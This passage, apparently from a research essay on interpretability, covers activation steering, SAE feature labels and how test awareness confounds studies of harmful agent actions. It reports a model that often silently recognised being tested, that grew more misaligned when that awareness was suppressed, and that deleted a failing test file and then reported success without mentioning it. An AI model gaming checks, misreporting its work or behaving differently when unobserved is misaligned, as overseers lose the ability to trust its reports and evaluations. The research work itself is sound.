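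Steering has a different weakness. A vector can change behaviour by pushing the model into a state it never reaches by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs in the past tense and Llama to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the natural change in activations in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. At the natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying the right activations into every later layer. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that steering in a straight line tends to push a model's predictions outside their normal range.

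This is why step 4 sets the reading to a value from the harmless twin. If that change has no effect, the signal may still be present. When Shih and colleagues copied all the right activations into a single layer at one token, it had almost no effect, even though the model can clearly use that information. Researchers should repeat the change across many layers and tokens before they conclude that a representation has no influence.

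Random directions may also be too weak a control. In Llama, only the intended vector had a large effect, but in Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same size worked at least as well as the intended one. A random direction had a much weaker effect. The study should therefore include directions for unrelated concepts, such as verb tense.

Labels on SAE features need the same caution. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) strengthened a Qwen feature labelled as the model's disclaimer that it is an AI. Disclaimers fell from 87.5% of answers to none, and at a middle strength the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for coffee's effects on health that steered well at strength 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. A "guilt" label could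 be just as misleading, so researchers should test the feature at several strengths.

Removing only one feature can also miss a signal if other features serve as backups. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features they could suppress one at a time without harming Qwen's recipes or car instructions. When they suppressed all three together, the model filled its sentences with placeholder words. A standard check for repetition and length can pass text with only a third of the normal variety of words, so the study should also measure word variety.

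The last limit is access to model weights. Without them, researchers can test a closed model's behaviour on the paired tasks but can't do the rest of the experiment. They would have to use open models and hope the results carry over to closed ones, or persuade a company to run the study on its own model.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may leave the photographs alone because it thinks someone is watching. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the clear cases, the model didn't mention being tested, and the evidence came from a verbalizer. For comparison, only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) that Anthropic examined from staff's real coding sessions showed signs of awareness.

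Unspoken awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, highly autonomous agents in high-stakes situations, and agents that discovered something unethical. A study of harm would probably use scenarios like these. The model's alignment scores on them weren't obviously different, but that comparison can't show how the model would have behaved without the suspicion.

Anthropic also steered an earlier version of the model against three directions, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. As controls, it used vectors from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. Suppressing awareness of being tested or monitored caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. Helping users with harmful requests increased most, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model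 still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

These results suggest a serious problem for the paired design, because a task in which the agent could destroy someone's only photographs looks more like a safety test than the harmless version does. The candidate direction would then partly represent "this is a test". Removing it could make harmful actions more common without changing how often harmless ones occur, as in the worked example, even if the model had no harm signal.

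Concern about grading can cause similar confusion. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Around the deletion, the verbalizer described worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". Features for knowingly breaking rules and for possible harm were also active. Anthropic didn't test whether any of these states affected the model's actions, but the case shows that a state accompanying a destructive action may be about the agent's score rather than the damage.

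Researchers can reduce the problem by computing a test-awareness direction from separate prompts and subtracting it from the candidate, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with unrelated variation in their emotion vectors. This depends on how accurately the direction captures test awareness, and Anthropic's probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Researchers can also suppress test awareness in every condition and check whether removing the candidate still makes harmful actions more common.

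More realistic tasks also help. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound like ordinary use, measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all of them, although some of the drops were within the noise. Reading the model's answers isn't enough to tell whether it suspects a test. The verbalizer found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it.

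Real transcripts, cut just before a destructive action, would look least like a test. They don't come with matching harmless versions, so researchers would have to write these by changing a few words, such as which device had failed.
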